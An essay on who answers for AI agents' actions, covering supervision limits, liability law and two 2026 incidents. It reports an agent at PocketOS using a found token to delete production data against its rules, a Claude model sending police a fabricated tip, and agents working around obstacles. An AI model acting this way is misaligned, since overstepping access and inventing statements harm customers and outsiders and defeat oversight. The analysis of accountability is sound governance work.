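There is evidence that accountability can reduce automation bias. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) notes that greater proficiency with AI does not reliably protect people from this bias. It fell when researchers made participants accountable for the accuracy of their decisions or for their overall performance. The testers who approved dangerous commands had little to lose, so this finding partly answers the doubt about them. But an owner might still not stay alert through thousands of requests, because alertness also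 depends on the number of requests.

In their review, Lerner and Tetlock favour judging people on how they decided rather than on the outcome. People who expect to explain how they decided have a reason to consider the evidence against their first idea, while people who will be judged only on the result may continue with a failing plan, hoping it will succeed.

Later work complicates this. In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to different kinds of accountability. Those who answered for the accuracy of their forecasts did better than those who answered for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time, though the second group was better at sharing useful knowledge. The forecasters received results throughout the tournament, so they had many chances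 to learn from them.

How to judge an agent's owner probably depends on how often results arrive. Suppose the customer-service agent gives a wrong refund on 1% of its 1,000 daily tickets. That averages 10 a day, and with random variation the count would fall between 4 and 16 on nearly all days. If the error rate doubles, the average rises to 20, and the owner of the refund policy can notice within a few days. It is fair to judge that owner partly on the number of wrong refunds, as long as someone audits enough tickets to count them.

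The chief data officer expects an unrecoverable loss only about once in 12 years. Her results will therefore be almost no evidence of how well she works, so the company should judge her on her process, as the "reasonable steps" test does for senior managers. But the review has to examine the substance of her decisions. Auditors of the Nimrod aircraft looked only at process and missed a fire risk. A good reviewer might ask what the chief data officer changed after the last failed drill, or what evidence would persuade her to cut off an agent's access.

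Many policy owners need both kinds of judgment. A limit on small refunds produces results every day, while a rule against transferring large sums may go untested for years.

### How many agents one person can answer for

Lichtenberg (2026), in *'Intelligence may be scalable, but accountability is not'*, discusses an Accenture and Wharton report on agents. Wharton professor Eric Bradlow was reminded of Charlie Chaplin's factory worker in *Modern Times*, who cannot keep up with an assembly line that keeps speeding up.

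Suppose one person supervises several agents, each agent needs help once an hour, and each request takes an average of five minutes to understand and answer. Twelve agents would fill the supervisor's whole hour, but the practical limit is lower because requests arrive at irregular times and some take longer than others. Under the simplest queueing formula, a request waits about 5 minutes on average with six agents, 25 minutes with ten, and 55 minutes with eleven.

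If the agent stops until the supervisor replies, the wait may cause only a delay. The wait is more dangerous if software raises an alarm but the agent continues. An agent that makes a tool call every five seconds will make another 300 calls during a 25-minute wait. AIhub, in a feature on what it calls an "accountability vacuum", warns that autonomous systems act faster than human oversight can intercept them. A company can let a supervisor oversee more agents by making flagged agents pause automatically, since the supervisor then doesn't have to respond before they act again.

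The calculation also assumes that agents run into problems independently. If all ten use the same model, a bad update might give the supervisor ten problems at once. One person may then need the power to suspend the whole group with a single command.

One person can direct many more agents if software checks their work. For example, if dozens of agents write a mathematical proof in a form that software can verify, the software can reject faulty steps, so the researcher directing them does not have to read every line. A person still has to check that the agents are proving the intended statement, but that statement is far shorter than the proof.

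Most office work has no such checker. Nothing can automatically confirm that a recommendation of one supplier over another is sound, and dozens of agents would soon produce more recommendations than their owner could judge. The number of agents one person can answer for therefore depends less on the agents than on how easily the person can check their work. An outcome owner's workload depends on the number of warnings to investigate, so eighty agents that trigger few warnings may require about as much effort as eight.

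### The powers an owner needs

To prevent a harm, an owner first has to see it coming, which the operators at Three Mile Island could not. If the harm has already started, the owner must be able to stop it. Stopping one run does not prevent the same harm in the next, so somebody also has to fix the cause. The owner should also be able to refuse to let the agent run, or to refuse the role until the other powers are in place. All of this takes resources, such as time, staff and money for tests.

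The five units of ownership provide these powers to very different degrees.

| Unit of ownership | See | Stop | Change | Refuse | Get resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | The request, often without its context | That step | Nothing beyond the step | One step at a time | Rarely, because the requests set the pace |
| Task | The result, and sometimes the progress | Their own run | The request | Yes, unless the employer insists on agents | Rarely |
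| Configuration | Test results and logs | Every run of that version | Most of it, but often not the model | Before release | If testing has a budget |
| Policy | Totals and blocked requests | Any action the rules can block | The rules | By leaving an action off the permitted list | If engineers are available to enforce the rules |
| Outcome class | Warning signs from many agents | Only with authority over access | Only through other teams | Only with a veto | Depends on seniority |

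The owners of configurations and policies get most of these powers with the job. The owner of an outcome class gets the fewest, despite having the widest responsibility, so the company has to grant them separately and in writing. Approvers and task-setters have control over small matters but cannot repair the agent. An approver who keeps rejecting the same bad request needs a way to make the person who released the agent fix it.

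A job title doesn't guarantee the powers in the table. A sponsor in Microsoft Entra can stop an agent but not correct it, and may never have had a real chance to refuse the role. Britain's law on self-driving vehicles at least requires the consent of the individual a company nominates.

If an owner lacks one of the powers, the company can either supply it or reduce what the owner answers for. In the second case, whoever holds the missing power should answer for the rest. For software development, Treude suggests recording responsibility separately for starting an action, approving a plan, carrying out a change and putting it into use. A programmer who asked for a change would then not automatically answer for a colleague's decision to release it to customers. SmarterArticles reports that a group at Harvard would apply a similar idea to the law, classifying agents as medieval English law classified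 dogs, foxes and wolves, and placing liability on whoever actually controls the agent.

A company can test an owner's powers before anything goes wrong by asking the owner to find out what an agent is doing, suspend it, correct one setting and restart it, and timing each step. The owner may need a technician's help, but it should be clear which technician has to act and that they cannot simply decline. If the exercise takes two hours and the agent could empty an account in ten minutes, the company needs an automatic limit on payments, regardless of who the named owner is.

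## How ownership divides among several organisations

An owner can suspend or correct only the parts of an agent that their own organisation controls. Many agents run on one company's model inside a second company's product, use a third company's tools and do work for a fourth. An owner at the fourth company can switch the agent off, but cannot retrain the model or inspect the product's code.

### One email, five parties

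*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an agent that handles customer complaints. An employee asks it for a draft reply. The employer has connected the agent to customer records and outgoing email, and the company that built the application has set it to send messages without confirmation. If the agent emails private information to the wrong person, the employee's request alone does not explain the leak.

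If the model comes from a separate developer and the email service from a separate supplier, each party sees a different part of what happened.

| Party | What it can usually see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own tests of the model, and perhaps the text the agent sent to it | How the model behaves for everyone |
| Platform provider | The agent's standing instructions and often its logs | Whether the agent asks before sending |
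| Deployer | Its customer records and the agent's permissions | Which records and tools the agent can use |
| User | The request and the reply | The wording of the request |
| Tool supplier | The message and the account that sent it | Whether that account can send email |

The email service handles the leaked details but can't tell whether the recipient was entitled to them. The developer could make the model more careful in general but knows nothing about the deployer's customers. The platform provider and the deployer could each have prevented the leak by changing one setting, so each can truthfully say that the other could have stopped it.

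Ownership is harder to assign when an agent chooses its own helpers. Srinivasan (2026), writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog, considers a lead agent from one company that hands work to a second company's agent, which calls on a third company's. No person chose that combination, and the deployer may not know which agents worked on its behalf. The US rules on defective components assume that a manufacturer picked the parts beforehand. A court would have to decide whether the lead agent's maker had "assembled" a product from parts it never specified.

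### The defence that California removed

California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. Under this section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. These three verbs could cover nearly everyone in the email example.

The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban narrow. PolicyRisk's *California AB 316* explains that defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it, and can present evidence that somebody else was at fault. The platform provider could not blame the agent for the leaked email, but it could blame the deployer for connecting the agent to every customer's records. The deployer could reply that the product should have required approval before sending. Srinivasan points out that the law does not determine how to divide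 the liability between them. The customer still needs a legal claim, such as negligence, because AB 316 only removes a defence.

There is no federal equivalent. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October the White House preferred lawsuits to new rules as a way to keep AI safe. Experts doubted that existing US law covers agents that go rogue, and Congress was drafting bills.

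### Defective software in Europe

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Liability is strict, so an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that anyone was careless.

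Suppose a family's home agent permanently deletes their photographs because its model mistakes the only copies for duplicates. The family can claim against the company that made the agent. If the model that company built into the agent was defective, they can also claim against the model's developer. When both companies are liable, the family can recover the full amount from either, and the companies settle their shares between themselves. Neither company can use its terms of service to exclude its liability to the family.

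The directive also eases the problem of tracing a failure. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. If the family shows that the defect or its role in the damage is likely, but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume it. The company can then try to rebut the presumption.

A company that only uses an agent is not normally liable under the directive, but it can become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the agent outside the original maker's control. The original maker remains responsible for defects that its updates introduce. This is close to configuration ownership, since whoever made the version that caused the damage is liable.

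The directive covers death, injury, property damage and the loss of data that people don't use for work. A breach of privacy or an unfair refusal of a job does not qualify by itself, so the customer in the email example would have to rely on data protection law. A business that loses its own database cannot claim under the directive, because only individuals can.

### Duties before any harm

Unlike product liability, which begins with damage, the EU's AI Act imposes duties beforehand. The Act defines a "provider" as whoever puts an AI system on the market under its own name, which in the email example would be the platform provider. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. The provider of such a system must manage its risks, test it, and design it to keep logs and allow human oversight.

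The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act therefore comes close to requiring owners with real power, but it does not require one person to answer for the result.

These roles can change. An employer that uses a general office agent to rank job applicants may turn it into a high-risk system and take on the provider's duties. The provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its tools or components must agree in writing on what information and technical access the provider will get. Most free, open-source tools are exempt from this requirement.

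None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts, according to *The National Law Review* (July 2026). Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025. They must give companies that build on their models enough documentation to understand what the models can and cannot do.

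Even when all the duties apply, they may not fit an agent that calls another company's tool during a run. Srinivasan argues that responsibility then spreads across the deployer and the providers of the model, the system and the tool, none of whom can see the whole chain.

### The vendor as the employer's agent

A US court is considering whether a software vendor can be liable for decisions that its customers describe as their own. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs through the screening platform of the software company Workday. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) reports that he was rejected every time, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

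US discrimination law covers employers and their "agents", meaning those who legally act for them. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the theory is that Workday itself is the agent, because employers allegedly delegated part of their hiring to it. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the case continue on this theory. Mobley alleged that the software helped decide which applicants went forward, rather than applying employers' criteria "in a rote way". Lin contrasted this with a spreadsheet program that an employer uses to filter out everyone over forty, whose maker would not be the employer's agent.

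Chang thinks courts should ask how much weight the vendor's output carries. If recruiters are free to reject a recommendation but almost never do, the vendor has in effect made the decision. This test would matter well beyond hiring, because many people who nominally approve an agent's work approve nearly all of it.

A legal agent works under the principal's control. Chang argues that employers have the right to control Workday even though they cannot inspect its decision rules. They can switch features off, audit the results, overrule a particular rejection or end the contract. These are real powers, but an employer that can't see why the software prefers one applicant may not know when to use them.

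The court has not decided whether Workday discriminated against anyone. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age claim. On 22 June 2026 she ruled that Workday must also face claims under California law and a claim that its software treats gaps in work history as signs of disability, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday denies the allegations and says its tools do not make hiring decisions.

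More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that on 10 November Workday asked Judge Lin to break up this group and to reject group claims over race, sex, age and disability that could cover millions of applicants. Workday argues that each customer switches on and configures the features, and each employer's recruiters decide whom to reject, so a court would have to decide separately for each job whether Workday was the employer's agent. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

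Chang's own test partly supports this argument. If liability depends on how closely recruiters follow the software's recommendations, Workday could be an agent of one employer and only a supplier to another that uses the same product. Workday would then need to know how each customer uses the recommendations, and it may not be able to see that.

Since October 2025, California's employment regulations have defined an "agent" as anyone who acts for an employer to perform a function that employers traditionally perform, including through an automated decision system. This definition covers the vendor but does not make the software itself a legal agent.

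### What regulators said in 2026

On 8 October Richard Nevinson, director of technology regulation at the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), said that "the fact AI agents act with autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance". Heaton, who advises businesses on technology, reports this in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* (2026) and takes it to mean that responsibility for personal data lies mostly with the business that uses the agent.

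The ICO had questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute about tests in which agents reportedly bypassed protections and reached outside systems. According to Neely (2026), in *AI agents*, it had not found anyone in breach. The ICO also acknowledged that the way developers train models makes it technically difficult to comply with data protection law, and it is discussing the limits of that law with the government.

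Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, reports that the ICO asked for evidence by 20 November on matters including who counts as the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. The answers will inform a statutory code. In the email example, the controller is almost certainly the deployer, which chose to let an agent answer complaints. This is less clear if the platform provider's agent decides for itself to look up a customer's history with another company, because the deployer never chose that use of the data.

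Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said at a Reuters event on 25 September that he would keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". He said that when AI companies claimed a system had escaped human control, the audit trails later showed that it had done what someone told it to do. He said he would rely on the FTC's existing powers. Brinsa notes that these remarks are not law.

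Ferguson's description does not fit every case. The agent at PocketOS broke its written safety rules, although it used only the access available to it. But an agent can disobey without being an independent actor, because people decide what it can reach. For an owner, Ferguson's more useful point is that records should show who gave the agent its instructions and access.

As an FTC commissioner in 2024, Ferguson opposed the agency's case against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate consumer reviews. He thought a supplier of a product with lawful uses should be liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the customer would use it to break the law. On that view, the platform provider in the email example would not be liable just because its product can send email, but it might be if it had told customers that the agent only wrote drafts.

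### Who should pay

In Australia, a user asked an agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. It allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another person from the class, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). People often argue about which of the companies behind such an agent should pay together with a separate question, whether they should pay whenever it causes harm or only if they failed to take reasonable precautions.

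The forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes making whoever deploys a model responsible for everything it does. A company that downloads a free model would still be responsible, because it runs the model. An injured customer also usually knows which business they dealt with, but may never have heard of the model's developer. The rule is less clear when a shop rents access to a model, because the shop puts it to use but the developer runs it on its own servers. The shop can also limit what the agent does but cannot repair the model. If one flaw affects 10,000 shops, each has to work around it, while the developer could fix it once.

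The best reason to hold the developer liable is that it can improve the model for everyone and is likely to know the most about its weaknesses. Rossini's *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (*Just Security*, 2 December 2026) finds essential gaps in liability for agents, especially for model developers. Weil's *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (*Just Security*, 2026) proposes three changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct.

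Liability is easy to assign when one company fills every role. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI and Liability* that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries and rejected the argument that users can check for themselves. Google had developed the model, built the product and published the summaries. But a developer that only supplies a model cannot see what access each deployer gives the model. If the developer had to pay for every accident, deployers would have less reason to restrict their agents.

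Lawfare objects more broadly that imposing liability too readily could delay the benefits of better AI, some of which may eventually reach people who never pay for it, for instance through fewer road accidents. This is a reason to be cautious about liability, but the companies also don't bear all the harm their systems do to outsiders. A rule that ignored that harm would encourage them to release too much too early.

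*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a scheme by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard, who would start by asking who, if anyone, controls the agent. The scheme sorts AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone answers for them, and is based on the medieval English rules for dogs, foxes and wolves.

| | Someone answers for it | Nobody clearly answers for it |
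|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | Pomeranian: a city's advice chatbot | Fox: an open model that thousands of people have copied and changed |
| Higher risk | Pit bull: software that ranks emergency patients | Wolf: agents that earn money and create more agents by themselves |

Under a scheme that treats AI agents like dogs, the owner of a Pomeranian must fix its mistakes and compensate anyone it harms, while the owner of a pit bull also faces closer regulation. The scheme is attractive because liability follows control. But two companies control the agent in the email example, since the platform provider decides whether it asks before sending and the deployer decides what it can read. The scheme is better at showing whether anyone is responsible than at dividing responsibility between the two companies.

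Dividing ownership also requires some way to deal with agents whose owners can't be identified. Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026) mentions an agent that spread false rumours about a person who had rejected its code for an open-source project. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) describes what appears to be the same incident, in which the agent presented itself as a human and its operator could not be identified. Weinstock suggests that a bank's website could refuse any agent without an identifier that names its owner, like a dog's collar, but this would not help against an agent that breaks in.

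Legal personality would make the AI system itself the defendant, as with the A-corp. In episode 44 of the podcast AXRP (2025), Peter Salib argues that letting AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue would make them less likely to attack humanity. Legal personality could also give an injured person a defendant with assets when no human operator can be found.

Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) reports Shruti Rajagopalan's view that legal personality is neither necessary nor sufficient. She argues that for two thousand years, non-human legal persons such as companies and Hindu idols have worked through human officeholders whom the law can question, prosecute and replace. An AI system with a bank account but no officeholder could pay damages, yet nobody would have to explain what happened.

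### How contracts move the cost

Whichever party the law holds liable, a contract can pass the cost to another. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's loss, often up to a limit. Suppose the customer whose details leaked wins $300,000 from the deployer. The platform provider has promised to indemnify the deployer for up to a year's fees, which come to $60,000. The developer has made the platform provider a similar promise, limited to $20,000.

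| Party | Pays out | Gets back | Final cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | $300,000 | $60,000 | $240,000 |
| Platform provider | $60,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Developer | $20,000 | Nothing | $20,000 |

The deployer bears 80% of the cost, even if the main fault was the platform provider's decision to send messages without confirmation. An indemnity can also protect the provider. Some coding tools' terms, for example, require customers to compensate the provider. If the injured customer had sued the platform provider, and the deployer had agreed to an unlimited indemnity of this kind, the provider could have recovered the whole $300,000 from the deployer.

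Chang considers this reallocation normal. Workday already negotiates indemnities with more than ten thousand business customers, and he thinks the law should place liability on whoever had the power to decide and let the companies bargain from there. Large companies can probably do that, but a small shop that has to accept a supplier's standard terms can't, so it may end up paying for risks that only the supplier could reduce.

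Srinivasan suggests that legislators could make each company liable for the full amount, divide liability among the companies by fault, or presume that the lead agent's developer is mainly responsible unless it shows otherwise. The presumption would give that developer a reason to keep good records and choose reliable partners. But it could be unfair if the deployer had insisted on a dangerous partner, so the deployer's choices would have to count as evidence against the presumption.

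An indemnity is also worth only what the company behind it can pay, and it doesn't give the deployer any more control over the agent. The deployer's owner could collect $60,000 and still be unable to make the agent ask before it sends the next email. The contract therefore needs to give the owner access to the logs and name someone at the platform provider who can change that setting. An owner who accepts a contract without these terms should answer for that choice, but the provider is still responsible for the fault in the product.

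## Combined schemes tested on two incidents of 2026

A company can combine the five units of ownership instead of choosing one. It could name an owner for each, and use decision ownership only for a few dangerous steps. Under this layered approach, owners answer for what they control, and one owner's mistake does no damage if another catches it.

The benefit depends on the layers failing for different reasons. If two checks each miss one dangerous action in 20, and their misses are unrelated, together they will miss only one in 400. If every action that gets past one check also gets past the other, they will still miss one in 20.

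### Singapore's division of work

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI is an official example of layering. IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework advises organisations to limit an agent's risks before launch, make people accountable for the agent, add technical controls, and tell users what they need to know. It states that people can't continuously watch everything agents do at scale, but still holds the deploying organisation and its human overseers accountable.

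The framework suggests duties for four groups within the organisation. The last column of the table is an inference, because the framework does not use the five units.

| Group | Suggested duties | Closest unit of ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders, such as directors and department heads | Set goals, permitted uses and limits on data; decide how problems reach senior staff | Policy |
| Product teams | Design, test, release and monitor the agent; teach people to use it | Configuration |
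| Cybersecurity teams | Set minimum protections; attack the agent to find weaknesses | Policy |
| Users | Attend training, follow the rules, report faults promptly | Task |

The framework also includes some decision ownership. It recommends checkpoints before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and when an agent does something unusual, such as opening a database unrelated to its work. For the riskiest actions, the company can require the approver to write a justification.

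None of the four groups is accountable for a particular kind of harm, such as loss of customer data. The framework leaves "organisations" to judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable. It also assigns duties to groups, and a product team might have 20 members. IMDA offers the division only as an illustration, so a company can name a person for each group but doesn't have to. An agent's identity can likewise be linked to a department or a supervising agent instead of a person.

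The accounting firm PwC comes closer to naming one person. Its Singapore office uses three agents to draft sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" confirms the business need for the application and remains accountable for its responsible use and for human oversight. A risk team advises on controls, a technical team builds the application and manages changes to the model, and specialists check each draft before anyone relies on it. This works well for drafts because a specialist can correct a bad paragraph, but an agent that can delete files may do so before anyone has time to intervene.

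IMDA advises deployers to specify in their contracts with suppliers who is responsible for security, performance and data protection. It also advises them to ask for access keys with narrow permissions, a separate identity for each agent, and logs of each agent's tool calls. If a supplier can't provide these, the deployer should consider another supplier, build its own agent, or give the agent less to do.

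### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent in the programming tool Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of a product for trying out changes. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, describes what happened next in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

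The agent ran into a mismatch in its login details and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. To do this it needed an access token, a string of characters that works like a password for software. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it also let anyone holding it delete volumes.

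The agent sent one command, and Railway's system carried it out without requiring confirmation. Within nine seconds, the live database and the backups in the same volume were gone.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, in a public post within ten minutes. Cooper replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect their cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

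Crane wrote his account before he knew that the data had survived. Mahmoud Abdelwahab reports in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, published by Railway, that the company kept separate off-site copies and recovered all of the data, including the rental firms' records. The firms still lost at least a Saturday.

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken, including one against destructive commands that the user had not requested. It also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but Crane confirms that the rules match both Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's own. He counts the two sets of instructions as two safeguards that failed together. Both relied on the same model obeying written instructions, so a model that disregarded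 one could easily disregard the other.

Crane mentions no owners of the five kinds, so all of this table's second column is inference. An asterisk marks inferences in the other columns.

| Unit of ownership | Likely owner | Could they have prevented it? | Would they have learned of it promptly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | A developer at PocketOS who approved the agent's commands | Yes, if the command had waited for approval and the developer knew the volume held live data* | Yes, before the command ran* |
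| Task | Whoever gave the agent the job in staging | Hardly, because the job was routine and nobody asked for a deletion* | Yes, PocketOS knew within ten minutes |
| Configuration | Whoever set up Cursor for PocketOS | Yes, by running the agent where it could not read the token* | Yes, within ten minutes |
| Policy | Crane, who created the token; at Railway, whoever set the rules for deletion | Crane perhaps, with a narrower token*; Railway yes, by making deletions reversible* | Yes, Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes |
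| Outcome class: loss of customer data | Crane, as founder | He could have avoided most of the harm by keeping a recent backup elsewhere* | Yes, within ten minutes |

Crane complains that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered narrower ones, including tokens for a single project, but concedes that its website did not make the right choice obvious. They may be talking about different limits, since Railway's project tokens restrict which project the software can reach, while Crane also wanted to restrict what it could do there. Web addresses usually belong to the live product, so a token for that product alone might still have let the agent delete the live database.

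Railway's part is clearer. Customers who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through its API took effect at once. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident, another customer deleted the wrong volume through the API and asked for help in a forum thread, *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026). In a duplicate thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that such deletions were permanent. By 1 May, Railway (2026) had extended the 48 hours to API deletions. Whoever owned the rule that API deletions were immediate could therefore have prevented the damage with a feature Railway already had, and may have had a recent warning.

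### A tip to the Philadelphia police

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. The model was taking part in an automated test at Anthropic, in which it had to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out sending forms.

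The model found a form for tips on a page about a murder. It wrote "I may have information regarding this case" and added that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. The site contained no description of a suspect. The model sent the form with the name and contact fields empty.

The police later found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On 28 September, 72 days after the model sent the tip, Anthropic discovered what had happened. The police say the company told them on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Anthropic says it told them on 8 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident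 "unacceptable".

The company disclosed the tip on 9 October, along with other unintended actions by its models. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of these cases as minimal. In Philadelphia this was partly luck, since a detective could have wasted days on the tip if nothing had marked it as spam.

Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone. In most of the other cases, Claude worked around an obstacle instead of stopping, much as the agent at PocketOS did. One model found working access tokens in the settings file of a local government's property map and used them. An owner who now leaves a token within an agent's reach can hardly claim that the result was impossible to foresee.

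The table uses the same asterisk, and its second column is again an inference throughout.

| Unit of ownership | Likely owner | Could they have prevented it? | Would they have learned of it promptly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | A person who approved each form before the model sent it | Yes, because an invented tip to the police is easy to recognise* | Yes, before the model sent it* |
| Task | The researcher who set up the test | Yes, by using saved copies of web pages* | No, Anthropic took 72 days |
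| Configuration | Whoever approved the model and its internet access for this test | Yes, by blocking outgoing forms* | No, for the same reason |
| Policy | Whoever wrote the list of forbidden actions | Probably, by adding forms to the list and enforcing it in software* | No, and a check for forbidden actions might have found nothing wrong* |
| Outcome class: false statements to outsiders | A senior manager who owned any harm not on the company's list | Only with authority over the test* | No, unless someone was looking for this kind of harm* |

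Only the approver would have learned of the tip in time, but approval is hard to provide for automated tests on this scale. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for signs that the company's models had broken into outside systems. A first pass left 9.2 million that needed a closer look. Anthropic had Claude read these because, at one minute each, they would have taken 77 people a year.

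That search found no further break-ins as serious as the four Anthropic already knew about. Even if it covered the July test, it could easily have missed a politely worded form. Someone who owned the problem of false statements to outsiders would have had a reason to request a different search, for every form a model had sent to a real website.

### Who noticed

The deletion at PocketOS involved four companies, and the customer knew about it within minutes. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic trained the model, built the test and ran it, but took ten weeks to notice the harm. Involving fewer companies made it easier to identify who was responsible, but didn't help anyone detect the harm.

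The difference probably comes from who was harmed. PocketOS's own product stopped working, but Anthropic's test carried on as usual while the tip sat with the police, who had no reason to suspect that software had written it. The owner of harm to outsiders therefore can't rely on a failure in the company's own systems to reveal it.

One remedy is to have agents identify themselves and give a contact address on any form they send. In this case, the ban on entering personal data may have led the model to leave the contact fields empty. Another remedy is to let outsiders look for harms the company has not thought of. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an organisation that oversees AI systems, welcomed Anthropic's disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification.

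After the incident, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also built a tool that blocked every case in the report in the company's tests. The ban is safer for now, because the tool has been shown to work only on cases Anthropic already knew about.

### What extra owners cost

Adding owners creates more boundaries of responsibility to argue over. Five owners have ten boundaries between pairs of them, and adding one contact at each of three suppliers raises that to 28. Accounts of the PocketOS incident place the blame differently, and all of them may be partly right. Crane blames Cursor, Railway and the way Railway stored backups, and has left the question of Anthropic's model for later. Railway points to the token's excessive powers. The Freedom of the Press Foundation partly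 blames a decision to give the agent access to the live product. Crane would presumably reply that the agent was working in staging and that nobody at PocketOS knew what the token could do.

Layering also takes time. Suppose a company has 50 agents and releases a new version of each one every month. If the approver spends an hour on each release, that is 50 hours a month. If the owner of the limits and the owner of the most serious harm must each do the same, the total is 150 hours, roughly a full-time job.

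Small companies may gain little from a layered chart. At PocketOS, Crane created the token, questioned the agent, dealt with Railway and helped rebuild the bookings, so his name would probably have been in most rows. The chart would have added forms but no second person to check anything. An outside review of his backups might have helped him more.

In a larger company, layering can bring back the problem of many hands. An inquiry into the Philadelphia tip could find that several owners each had a way to prevent it, so each was partly at fault. Each could honestly account for their own part, but it might still be nobody's job to call the police.

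### A rule for breaking ties

A company can limit these problems by deciding beforehand who answers when several owners are involved. IMDA's division of responsibilities includes no such rule, but a workable one could have three parts:

1. As soon as anyone discovers a harm, the owner of that class of outcome takes charge, repairs what they can and tells the people affected.
2. If several owners could have prevented the harm, the one who could have done so with the least effort, given what they knew or should have known, answers for the cause and leads the correction.
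3. If the owners can't agree within ten working days, a manager above them decides. Until then, the owner of the outcome answers for the cause as well.

The middle part borrows from the economics of accident law, which calls such a person the cheapest cost avoider.

At PocketOS, Crane would take charge at once as the owner of customer data. He did this anyway, helping the rental firms without needing to know whether Cursor or Railway was at fault.

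The next step compares what each owner would have had to do to prevent the deletion. The person who set the task is ruled out, because no reasonable change to a routine request would have prevented it. An approver would have had to spot one bad command among many harmless ones. Crane could have looked for a narrower token, but Railway had not made that choice obvious, and a narrower token might not have helped. Whoever set up Cursor could have kept stored tokens out of the agent's reach, perhaps in an afternoon, which would also have protected every other token on the machine. That person should have known that written rules might not stop the agent, since a member of Cursor's team had publicly acknowledged a serious bug in one of its safeguards in December 2025.

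Within PocketOS, then, the configuration owner is responsible for the cause. That person has to move the tokens, check what else the agent can read, and show Crane that the agent can no longer reach the live database. Crane is still responsible for the lack of a recent backup outside Railway.

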